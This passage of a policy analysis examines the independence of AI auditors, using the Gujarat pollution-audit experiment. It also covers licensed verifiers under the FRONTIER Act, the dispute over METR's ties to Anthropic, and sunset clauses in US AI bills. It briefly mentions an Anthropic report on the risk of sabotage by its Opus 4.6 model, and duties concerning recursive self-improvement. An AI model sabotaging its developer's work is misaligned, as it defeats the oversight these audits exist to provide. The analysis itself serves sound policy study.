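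The engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors or telling the regulator what they found. This let the researchers compare how honest the auditors were under each system.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant. The engineers found that 59% did. Auditors reported readings just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, for 73% of plants, but only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in that range, because the plant passes without looking suspiciously clean.

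Across all pollutants, about 56% of the engineers' readings at these plants met the legal limits, compared with nearly 85% of the auditors'. The new rules cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about five. They didn't end false reporting, since auditors still put 39% of plants in the narrow band for suspended particles, while the engineers put only 14% there.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more violations at the plants they couldn't choose or bargain with, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

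Plants also polluted less once their auditors were more honest. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could have been due to chance. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had evidence that those readings were genuine.

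Honest reports had this effect partly because the regulator was willing to act on them. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten plants.

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers had not randomised that change separately. They expected the parts to depend on one another. A plant can still bribe an auditor it didn't choose if nobody repeats the readings, and if plants choose their auditors, one with a reputation for leniency will keep finding work even when the readings are repeated.

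Engineers can measure a textile plant's chimney twice with the same equipment, but two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a frontier laboratory's safety framework is adequate. They could still repeat narrower tests, such as measuring how many pathogen requests get past a filter. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, while frontier AI might have three. With so few, random assignment would reveal less about which are lenient, but it would still take the choice away from the developer. The clearest lesson from Gujarat is that licences, the threat of losing them and compulsory rotation were not enough to prevent lenient audits when plants chose and paid their auditors.

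### Audits and licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check that it complies with its framework. A very large developer would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

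| Question | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | FRONTIER compliance audit | FRONTIER IVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | Plant | Researchers, at random | Developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs |
| Who pays? | Plant | Central fund | Developer | Developer, by implication |
| Who licenses? | Pollution regulator | Pollution regulator | Nobody | Under Secretary |
| Who gives access? | Plant | Plant | Developer, by legal duty | Developer, by legal duty |
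| Who can dismiss? | Plant | Not the plant | Developer; no rule against it | Developer; no rule against it |
| Who repeats the work? | Nobody routinely | Independent engineers, for 20% of readings | Nobody routinely | Another assessment, if the Under Secretary orders one |

The compliance audit has fairly good rules on conflicts of interest. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. This prevents the crudest arrangement, paying only for a favourable report. But the auditor still knows that the developer can hire someone more agreeable next year.

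The access rules are better than Gujarat's. The auditor can see unredacted documents, interview staff and examine systems. To protect secrets, the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking. These limits are understandable but could make it difficult to check the auditor's work later. The report must name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest, describe the method and explain any material departures from the framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

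An IVO would have much more power to embarrass its client. It must report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't delay a report it dislikes. The developer then has 14 days to say how it will respond to the recommended corrections, and the IVO has another seven days to say whether that response is adequate. If the IVO later learns something that undermines a favourable finding, it must send a further report within seven days.

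The verification section doesn't itself require the developer to make the corrections. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", and could perhaps use them to create such a duty, but the bill should state the duty outright. As written, a developer could apparently receive a damning report, describe an inadequate response, publish everything on time and change nothing else. The IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce for a possible emergency order only if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, and it must then do so within 72 hours.

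That weakness also keeps verification from becoming a licence for the model, because an IVO can't block a release or delay one by working slowly.

To get its own licence, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its methods, its staff's qualifications and any subcontractors. The Under Secretary must write rules on conflicts of interest and require IVOs to report where their money comes from. The Under Secretary must revoke a licence after finding any of the following:

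1. The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
2. The IVO departs from the plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
3. A material change compromises its independence from the industry.
4. Models it verified fail to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation.
5. New technology has made its methods obsolete.
6. It has failed to meet its other obligations under the verification section.

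Under a sensible exception to the fourth ground, an IVO can keep its licence if it identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and the developer's failure to make them caused the trouble. This gives the IVO a reason to report problems in writing, but it might also encourage the IVO to list every conceivable problem to protect itself, which would make the serious warnings harder to find.

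It would also be hard to revoke an IVO's licence if there were only two or three, because its clients would need another IVO. Congress seems to have anticipated this, since its auditing agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), would have to report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out and what threatens their independence. The report would give legislators early warning of a captured market, but the GAO could only recommend changes.

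The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits. After a catastrophe, victims could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the rules would be protected even then. Without some protection, small verifiers might be unable to buy insurance, leaving the market to a few giant firms. But immunity this broad removes one of the few outside pressures on IVOs to be strict, and Congress could instead have capped the damages for negligence.

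The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which is the bill's closest equivalent to the engineers' return visits in Gujarat. But the bill sets no minimum number, so a busy or friendly official might never order any. Congress could require CAISI or a second IVO to repeat a random fifth of each IVO's most important tests. It could also have the Under Secretary assign IVOs, while allowing a developer to object to one on specific security grounds. These two changes would do more for independence than adding more conflict-of-interest rules.

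### Illinois, California and the EU

Illinois has gone further than California by making outside audits compulsory in SB 315. California's SB 53 only requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators, so a developer could truthfully report that it uses them very little.

California bill AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol on a public state register and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. It wouldn't require developers to be audited, so it would add little to a newcomer's costs. A register helps buyers find a good auditor, but Gujarat's certified auditors show that it does little to stop buyers from choosing a lenient one.

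California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Certification was voluntary, but if the leading laboratories had all obtained it, a newcomer without a certificate would have had a harder time defeating such lawsuits than its rivals.

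The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, is mainly about testing models rather than auditing companies. It calls for signatories whose models pose systemic risk to bring in qualified independent evaluators. A developer is exempt if the model is similar to one whose safety it has already established, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

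The second exception is useful to a newcomer because a shortage of evaluators doesn't have to delay the newcomer's model. It also gives developers an incentive not to search very hard. A good compromise would be for the AI Office to offer an evaluator whenever a company says it can't find one.

### Markets for regulation

King traces the idea behind IVOs to April 2023, when Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set objectives, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best ways to meet them. Officials wouldn't have to write detailed technical rules that might soon be out of date.

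Ball proposed a voluntary version, in which a private body would check that developers who opted in met a heightened standard of care. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The government could authorise any number of these bodies, which would compete on price, technical standards and methods of checking. They could also pass safety information between developers, which is legally risky for competitors to do directly. Ball thought it essential to have more than one body because nobody yet knows which approach works best.

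A good argument against giving one organisation control of the standards is that the only approved test may suit the leading laboratories' models, leaving a newcomer with a different design no alternative. With several verifiers, the newcomer can look for one that understands its approach.

The same freedom lets a developer look for a verifier that will approve weak safeguards. King expects competition to reward quality, because no developer will want a verifier that charges more or is known to be slow or incompetent. But a verifier can offer the speed, competence and low price that clients want without being strict. Gujarat's auditors competed on price until many were charging less than the measurements cost. King responds that the government can revoke a lax verifier's licence, but Gujarat's regulator had the same power over auditors.

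Audits of frontier AI have some advantages over the pollution audits in Gujarat. IVOs would have only a handful of clients, so journalists and officials could read every report, and a famous laboratory may not want to be associated with a verifier that nobody takes seriously. Officials would also see an IVO's unredacted findings on request. But laxness is harder to detect when the harm is rare. A second visit to the chimney can expose a pollution auditor who lies, whereas ten years might pass without a disaster whether an IVO is careful or approves weak safeguards against pathogens.

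Competition seems much safer if verifiers compete on accuracy and developers don't choose among them. The government could assign the work, repeat some of it and give more to the verifiers whose findings held up. Verifiers would still have a reason to develop better tests. Developers could no longer switch to a cheaper or faster verifier, so the government would have to control fees and set deadlines.

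Assigning verifiers would be harder under Ball's voluntary scheme, since a developer that disliked its verifier could leave. It would lose its protection from lawsuits by doing so, so letting it leave might be fair. But the developers with the weakest safeguards would have the most reason to stay out, which makes a voluntary scheme a poor substitute for compulsory audits of the most dangerous models.

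### Evaluators with desks, and the dispute over METR

Amodei's September essay proposes giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to each frontier developer. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes his offer of "desks in our offices, access badges, and company laptops". The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and study how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately, and OpenAI did the same within a day.

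Sacks objected that METR, the non-profit evaluator Amodei had named, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". His claims about staff and about investors rest on different evidence.

METR has staff ties to AI companies, some of which it has disclosed. According to a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some laboratory staff. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had ended.

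That reply addresses the timing but not the wider problem that the field is tiny. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been close-knit and that former laboratory employees are well suited to the work. Both points are true, but critics could reasonably accept them and still want stricter rules on who works on which case.

The evidence about investors is weaker. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports the writer Kevin Bass's claim that Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps fund charities that support METR. Protos had not checked the claim. Moskovitz has said that his foundation holds all his Anthropic shares and that he does not personally benefit from them. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the charities Bass named, wrote that it had not received the shares.

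METR's published rules cover a different source of money. METR says it is funded by donations, and Curi reports that it has said it takes no funding from frontier laboratories. Its donation page, *Why donate?*, says it also can't accept donations made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction. In an undated forum post in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's head described a looser rule, saying METR was then open to donations from individual laboratory employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. METR's head also conceded that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

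The two statements may date from different times. Neither covers donors who own shares in a laboratory, the subject of Bass's claim. METR could settle much of the argument by publishing a rule on large investors and a list of its main donors' holdings. It also receives valuable model access and free tokens from the companies. Tokens are the units of text that developers normally charge customers to process.

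The five powers show that both sides have concentrated on the wrong weakness. On payment, METR is more independent than an auditor under the FRONTIER Act would be, because its client doesn't pay it a fee. But Anthropic selects METR, gives it access and can end the arrangement, and nobody licenses METR. SE Gyges similarly argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* thought that evaluators' fear of losing access to models was a much better criticism than their personal associations.

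Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The comparison is useful mainly for showing how the two differ, since a government sends bank supervisors and the bank can't remove them.

METR's published work doesn't settle whether it is too gentle with developers. In its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and judged whether the redactions were justified. This is valuable because outsiders can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing. Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarised another METR response as questioning the method of an Anthropic risk report while affirming that the risk was low, a conclusion that either an honest or a captured evaluator might reach.

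The Gujarat results give some reason to change the terms of auditors' work before replacing the auditors, because the same firms were more honest when plants couldn't choose or dismiss them and somebody repeated their measurements. But those auditors had mostly financial reasons to lie, whereas METR's critics worry about friendship and shared beliefs. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. An evaluator who eats lunch with the client's staff every day seems especially likely to lose impartiality this way.

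Embedded evaluators could still be very useful because they can notice problems between formal audits. A law could let a public body choose them, move them between companies every year or so, and forbid a developer from removing one without giving that body a reason. It could also let evaluators report incidents to the government without the company's approval. With these rules, embedding evaluators at Anthropic would be a real improvement on an annual visit.

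### Fees, shortages and waiting

Townhall's column, most of which Claude wrote, argues that audits are fixed costs that a large company can absorb and a start-up can't. Part of the cost is fixed, because every auditor has to learn how the company works before checking anything. But auditors have much less to examine at a start-up with one model and a hundred employees than at a laboratory with dozens of models and several thousand employees.

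Frontier audits are too new to have a going rate. If one cost $2 million, it would take 5% of annual revenue for Alder, the invented start-up with $40 million in revenue, and 0.004% for a company with $50 billion. The audit would equal 0.2% of the average of $1 billion a year that Alder spends on AI. Alder's investors would notice the expense, but it wouldn't determine whether the company could compete.

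Central payment would remove nearly all of the burden. If Alder and five incumbents with combined revenue of $150 billion each needed a $2 million audit, a levy proportional to revenue would charge Alder about $3,200. The payment rule that made auditors more honest in Gujarat could therefore also keep audit costs from putting newcomers at a disadvantage. The incumbents would object to paying for a competitor's audit, though the amounts would be trivial for them.

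The shortage of qualified people is a bigger problem than the fee. Under the FRONTIER Act, a compliance auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and most such experts have worked at or with the leading laboratories. METR's head described hiring as the main constraint on its work, made worse by "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. Protos reports that METR has since announced $71 million in new commitments over six months. That should help it match some of those salaries, but training enough people for a whole industry will take years.

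King hopes that former laboratory engineers, insurance veterans and staff from government institutes will set up new firms. Established contractors could also do the audits. Booz Allen, a defence and technology company, already evaluates AI systems for clients, and its head of AI told Curi that many existing evaluations leave out important things, such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. A firm like that has plenty of staff but may lack specialists in pathogens or loss of control.

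The FRONTIER Act lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment if it remains responsible for the whole and the subcontractor follows the same conflict-of-interest rules. This would help new verifiers enter the market without employing every kind of expert. It could also hide a lack of competition. If three IVOs all hired the same five biologists, a developer would get much the same opinion on pathogens from each, and one mistake could affect every developer.

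When auditors are scarce, incumbents are likely to get them first, because incumbents can offer several years of work and many auditors will already know their systems. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so its staff would presumably need less time to assess one of those companies than to assess Alder. An auditor might also turn down Alder because a small client isn't worth upsetting a large one. Having the government assign auditors would prevent this, as long as auditors had to accept the clients they were given.

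Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts that in August 2026 Sacks called the plans for a FINRA-style testing body "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He predicted that models would wait in line for their tests and that this would "slow us down horribly". His worry is fair for any scheme in which a model must pass before release, but it applies less well to some other proposals. A queue for private auditors could be worse than a government queue, because a private firm can choose to serve its best customers first.

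Under the FRONTIER Act, developers can release models without waiting for an audit. A company that becomes a large developer has 90 days to retain an auditor, or until the bill's first-year grace period ends if that is later, and can keep selling its models in the meantime. The danger is the penalty for missing that deadline. If Alder needed another 60 days because every competent auditor was busy, it could owe up to $60 million, more than its annual revenue. A court might well impose much less, but a start-up's lawyer has to consider the maximum.

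The bill allows for this problem with IVOs only in the general duty to retain one, which begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with room for a client. A company that becomes a very large developer after that has 90 days to retain an IVO, even if every one is full by then. Congress could fix both deadlines by suspending the penalty for a developer that every qualified auditor has refused, and by having the Under Secretary find it an auditor. A developer that merely disliked the available auditors would get no extension.

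## Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

Even a frontier AI law with sensible thresholds and honest auditors can outlast its purpose. Statutes normally stay in force until a legislature repeals them, and companies that benefit from an old rule have good reason to oppose repeal. Drafters can include a sunset clause, which ends a law or a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

Sunset clauses are common. Gersen (2007) found in *Temporary Legislation* that laws that expire unless Congress renews them make up a significant part of its work and have a long history in the United States and elsewhere. The case for using them in AI is that nobody knows what frontier models will be like in five years. But a sunset clause ends good rules as easily as bad ones, so its effect depends largely on who wants the law to end.

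### What happens if nobody acts

People sometimes use "sunset" for any provision that makes officials review a rule. Four devices do this, and they have very different effects when nobody acts.

| Device | Who has to act | If nobody acts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The legislature, to keep the law | The law ends | Disclosure duties in the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act |
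| Order that lapses | An official, to renew the order | The order ends | Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act |
| Review duty | An official, to publish a review | The rule stays | The FRONTIER Act's threshold reviews |
| Power to update | An official who wants a change | The rule stays | The Under Secretary's power to raise thresholds |

The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on reviews. The July U.S. House text schedules them for the framework requirements, the coverage thresholds and the market for independent verifiers. These reviews could be very useful, and officials can update some of the rules much faster than Congress can. But a company that benefits from a rule doesn't need to act when the rule is reviewed, because it stays in force whatever the review concludes.

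The bill's provisional emergency orders expire after 45 days and its final orders after 90. If the developer requests a hearing in time, a provisional order expires either at 45 days or seven days after the Secretary of Commerce decides the case, whichever is sooner. The Secretary can renew a final order any number of times, but keeping a model off the market for a year would take four written findings. A competitor that gained from the suspension therefore couldn't rely on it continuing by default.

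The time limits also create a risk that a dangerous model could go back on sale because officials missed a deadline. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and can't issue a second provisional order against the same conduct without materially different facts. The risk seems acceptable for an order against one company, because a single official can renew it in time, but renewing a statute is much harder.

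### The argument for a fresh vote

The durability channel works because a law stays in force if Congress does nothing. Suppose a bill needs approval from a committee and the full chamber in each house of Congress, then the president's signature. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, the bill becomes law only about a third of the time. A bill to repeal a bad rule would therefore fail about two times in three, even with strong support at every step.

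With a sunset clause, the companies that want to keep the rule are the ones that need a bill, and they have to succeed at all five steps while their opponents need to stop them at only one. The steps aren't fully independent, since a bill that is popular in one house is more likely to be popular in the other, but the example shows how much the default matters.

For the same reason, Congress put expiry dates on parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law it passed soon after the September 2001 attacks. Congress could have repealed those parts at any time, but its members knew that laws tend to survive through inertia. The expiry dates meant that someone would have to defend these powers again.

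### When incumbents like the rule, and when they don't

Suppose Congress requires a licence to train frontier models, and five laboratories hold one when the law is about to expire. They know the committee staff, have lobbyists, and can point to years of safe operation under the law. Many of the companies that the licence kept out will never have been founded, so they cannot lobby against renewal. The laboratories are the best-organised lobby for renewal, and they will probably get the law renewed.

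The PATRIOT Act shows how easily a temporary power can become permanent. Sixteen of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 Congress made 14 permanent. The other two lasted until 2020, when Congress failed to agree on another extension. The main beneficiaries were government agencies, but like incumbent companies, they had the advantage of already operating under the rules they wanted to keep.

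A sunset would still help the licence's opponents a little, because they could prepare for a vote on a known date, whereas under an ordinary law they would first have to persuade Congress to consider repeal. This may matter more in AI than elsewhere, since venture capital firms already lobby on behalf of start-ups.

Suppose instead that the law requires the five laboratories to pay for strict safety assessments, which they dislike. The requirement can expire simply because a committee chair is too busy to schedule a hearing or an unrelated dispute holds up the renewal bill, so the laboratories don't have to persuade a majority that the assessments are useless.

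This can happen even to a law that companies find useful. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies warn each other about cyber threats without antitrust liability. As of June 2026, it was due to expire at the end of the fiscal year, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a long-term renewal had stalled partly because of political objections to a government agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, rather than to the law itself.

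A sunset clause is most likely to remove the rules that leading companies dislike, and those are mostly not the rules that entrench them. This is a serious weakness in a measure meant to prevent entrenchment. At worst, a law that might have protected incumbents becomes one they can wait out, so they capture the regulation by weakening it.

How much the laboratories gain by waiting for a temporary law to expire depends on which rules, if any, would then apply. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models the renewal process and concludes that renewal depends on the underlying permanent policy, and on whether key legislators can accept it, rather than on the temporary policy itself. A laboratory that dislikes audits can let an audit law lapse if nothing would replace it, but it has a reason to bargain if an older, stricter law would come back into force.

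### Evidence from tax law and the states

Expiry dates don't always end benefits that companies want to keep. Congress created a temporary tax credit for companies' research spending in 1981, extended it many times, and made it permanent in 2015. The repeated renewals don't mean the credit was bad policy, since encouraging research is a reasonable aim.

Supporters of temporary tax laws say these laws make Congress more honest about costs. Official estimates cover only a limited number of years, called the budget window. Suppose the window is ten years and a tax break costs $1 billion a year. If the break is permanent, Congress sees a single estimate of $10 billion, however long the break lasts. If Congress must renew it every three years, it sees a $3 billion estimate at each vote, and over ten votes the estimates add up to the full 30-year cost of $30 billion.

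*Lasting legislation* (Kysar, 2011) disputes this benefit and argues that sunsets also harm the political process. One difficulty is that a legislator may find it easier to vote for $3 billion ten times than for $30 billion once. The budget argument also has little relevance to frontier AI law, because most of the cost falls on developers and wouldn't appear in an estimate of federal spending.

Kysar also doubts that sunsets tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. That claim matters more for AI. Congress would very likely know more about frontier models in 2030 than in 2027, but it could use that knowledge to amend a permanent law too. The sunset adds only a deadline, which doesn't help much if members spend the last month bargaining over unrelated bills.

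The evidence from US states is more encouraging. Many states set dates on which an agency or a regulation expires unless the legislature renews it, usually after a review. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a 2025 study he wrote with Jones. Sunsets on whole agencies were associated with the most consistent gains, although the size and durability of those gains varied considerably between states. Sunsets on individual rules became "symbolic deadlines" when there was no credible threat of expiry. They could also help, but only if legislators actually examined the rules and let them lapse unless they voted to keep them.

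These are associations, and part of the explanation may be that states with diligent legislators both take sunset reviews seriously and run their agencies better. The results also come from agencies with many ordinary duties, so they are weak evidence about a new body that tests AI models for a handful of companies. They still suggest that a sunset date achieves little unless legislators do substantial work before it arrives.

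The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes sunset reviews as a bargaining tool that lets a legislature reduce the executive's influence over state boards and agencies. An agency that needs the legislature's vote to survive has to take legislators' wishes seriously, even if the governor and interest groups want something else.

A sunset clause would give Congress leverage over CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models. Legislators could refuse to renew the centre until the administration let it publish its assessments again. However, a legislator close to one of the laboratories could use the same vote to demand gentler tests. The threat would also be rather hard to believe from legislators who wanted more public testing, since carrying it out would close the country's main public tester.

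### Three years in the Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed verifiers. According to DLA Piper, the disclosure and audit sections would have expired after three years, and the provision overriding state laws on AI development would have expired at the same time unless Congress renewed it.

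Some of the draft would have survived in a weaker form. It protected whistleblowers who reported violations of federal law on AI, and DLA Piper mentions no expiry date for that protection. But once the disclosure and audit duties expired, the protection would have covered reports about far fewer federal AI rules. CAISI would also have kept its new legal basis, although its authorised funding ran only to 2029.

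If the draft had become law on 1 January 2027, its duties and its pre-emption would have ended at the start of 2030. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would then presumably have come back into force, because pre-emption stops a state from enforcing a law but doesn't repeal it. Congress could have renewed the duties, the pre-emption, both or neither.

| What Congress renews | Federal duties | State frontier laws |
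|---|---|---|
| Both | Continue | Stay blocked |
| Neither | End | Return |
| Duties only | Continue | Return |
| Pre-emption only | End | Stay blocked |

The last outcome is the most worrying, since large developers would have no specific frontier duties at either the federal or state level. A company trying to weaken oversight would lobby for this outcome. Congress could rule it out with a sentence saying that pre-emption ends whenever the federal duties do.

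With that sentence added, the joint expiry would mean that each side lost something if the law lapsed. Companies that wanted to keep the states from regulating them would need votes from legislators who wanted the safety duties. This is the logic of *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*. But the bargain works only if the companies fear what the states would do. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are fairly mild, so a laboratory tired of federal verifiers might welcome their return. It would have more to fear if several states were about to pass much stricter laws.

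The draft would have suspended the states' ability to do that. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft's federal rules the best framework yet proposed, but thought its broad pre-emption of state law would make it harmful on balance. He was less concerned about losing existing state laws than about losing those that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029. He also worried that Congress, which finds it much harder than the states to pass AI laws, might lock in an inadequate 2026 framework indefinitely. A sunset on pre-emption reduces that danger only if Congress is willing to let pre-emption expire.

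Expiry wouldn't necessarily have helped a newcomer either. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines a frontier developer as a company with more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Alder, the invented start-up with $40 million in revenue, would have had no federal duties while the state laws were blocked. When the federal law expired and the state laws returned, Alder would have become subject to their basic reporting duties.

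### The FRONTIER Act has no general sunset

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, dropped the three-year limits. The July text has no general sunset and no end date for its narrower pre-emption of state law, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists neither. The bill's emergency orders lapse, but the disclosure duties, the licences for verifiers, the verifiers' protection from lawsuits and the limits on the states would continue until Congress changed them.

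In a press article published on 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reported that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, had said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" in criticising a three-year pre-emption provision in the "Frontier AI Act".

The most likely explanation is confusion between the June draft and the July bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia was one of 203 state lawmakers who signed a letter in June against the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act. His objection would apply more strongly to the July bill, whose restriction has no end date.

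On 19 November Trahan released a new summary of the bill under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full revised text had not come out by 29 November, so it could still include an expiry date. An expiry date would matter less if states could already go further than the federal law.

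### What expiry dates cost

Three years may be too short to learn whether a law works. Suppose Congress added a three-year sunset to the July text of the FRONTIER Act, and the Under Secretary licensed the first independent verifier a year after enactment. The largest developers would then have another year to hire a verifier, which would have up to six months to deliver its first report. That report could arrive two and a half years after enactment, with the second due on the day the law expired. Congress would have to decide whether verification worked after seeing perhaps one report on each company.

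The same timetable would discourage people from becoming verifiers. Suppose a new IVO costs $6 million to set up and then earns $3 million a year above its running costs. If it gets its first client at the end of year two, it recovers only $3 million of its investment before the law expires. A three-year renewal would bring in another $9 million, so the founders need at least a one in three chance of renewal to break even. A large defence contractor could take that risk more easily than a small group of specialists. Any resulting shortage of verifiers would hurt newcomers most.

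Public bodies would also find it harder to build expertise under a sunset clause. Bullock argues that the federal government can't build the expertise for complex regulation in days or even months, and should start as soon as possible. A good engineer may hesitate to leave a laboratory for an agency that could lose its main powers in three years. Developers that expect the law to lapse would also have a reason to spend as little as possible on compliance, for instance by hiring temporary consultants instead of building a permanent safety team.

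Under a sunset clause, investors in a start-up would have to guess which rules would apply by the time its model was ready. Permanent laws can change too, but they don't all come up for negotiation on the same day. Sunset clauses are meant to limit incumbents' political power, but each renewal bill gives incumbents' lobbyists a chance to ask for a new exemption or a weaker test in return for their support.

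Congress could avoid much of this by putting expiry dates only on the provisions most likely to protect incumbents. A licence to train models would be the best candidate, if Congress created one. In the FRONTIER Act, an end date would make sense for pre-emption and for the verifiers' protection from lawsuits, which they may no longer need once insurers understand the work. Incident reporting costs a small company little and gives no laboratory an advantage over its rivals, so it could be permanent, with scheduled reviews to keep it up to date.

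The term should also start when the duties do. The bill already ties the deadline for hiring an IVO to the first IVO licence, and a five-year sunset could run from the same day. If Congress had the GAO publish an evaluation a year before the law expired, members would have time to hold hearings and would depend less on the regulated companies for evidence.

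## How the features combine in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) combines size tiers, disclosure duties and two kinds of private audit. It leaves public testing to other bills and has no general expiry date. The tiers and audits work fairly well together. The problems come mostly from two other provisions, the licence that top-tier auditors need and the limits on what states may do.

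### From the June draft to the November rewrite

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan started with the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reported that two trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported it. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO union federation objected to the block on state laws. Democrats including Representative Ted Lieu, who had led the House's AI task force with Obernolte, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

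Saxena explains that the sponsors split up the draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. The rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, with a narrower limit on the states than in the draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and shows that the bill went to two committees on 23 July. In September Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

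Then the Democrats won Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that it would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems developing AI largely on their own. Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original bill, had not signed on to the changes. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless this one passes by early January, Trahan will have to reintroduce it, perhaps without him. She had not released the full new text by the end of November, so the details below come from the July version.

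### One challenger, three tiers

Alder, the invented start-up, has trained a frontier model, spent $3 billion on AI over three years and earned its first $40 million. Suppose its revenue now triples every year, it spends $2 billion, $3 billion, $5 billion and $8 billion on AI in the next four years, and the bill's initial grace periods have passed. The U.S. House text measures a company's revenue and spending on the first day of each month, over the previous 36 months. Each tier includes the duties of the tier below it.

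| When Alder enters | Duties added | Channel they might open |
|---|---|---|
| Year one: frontier developer | A report on each new or substantially modified model; critical incidents reported within 72 hours | Cost, though very little |
| 1 March of year two: large developer | A published framework; a yearly compliance audit; registration and a fee; a summary of internal risks, normally every three months | Cost; standard-setting, through the minimum requirements for frameworks |
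| 1 February of year six: very large developer | A licensed independent verification organisation (IVO); an assessment at least every six months; written responses to its recommendations | Permission, if no IVO will take Alder; standard-setting, through the IVO's methods |

The durability channel is open in every tier, because none of these duties expires. Emergency orders can also reach a developer in any tier.

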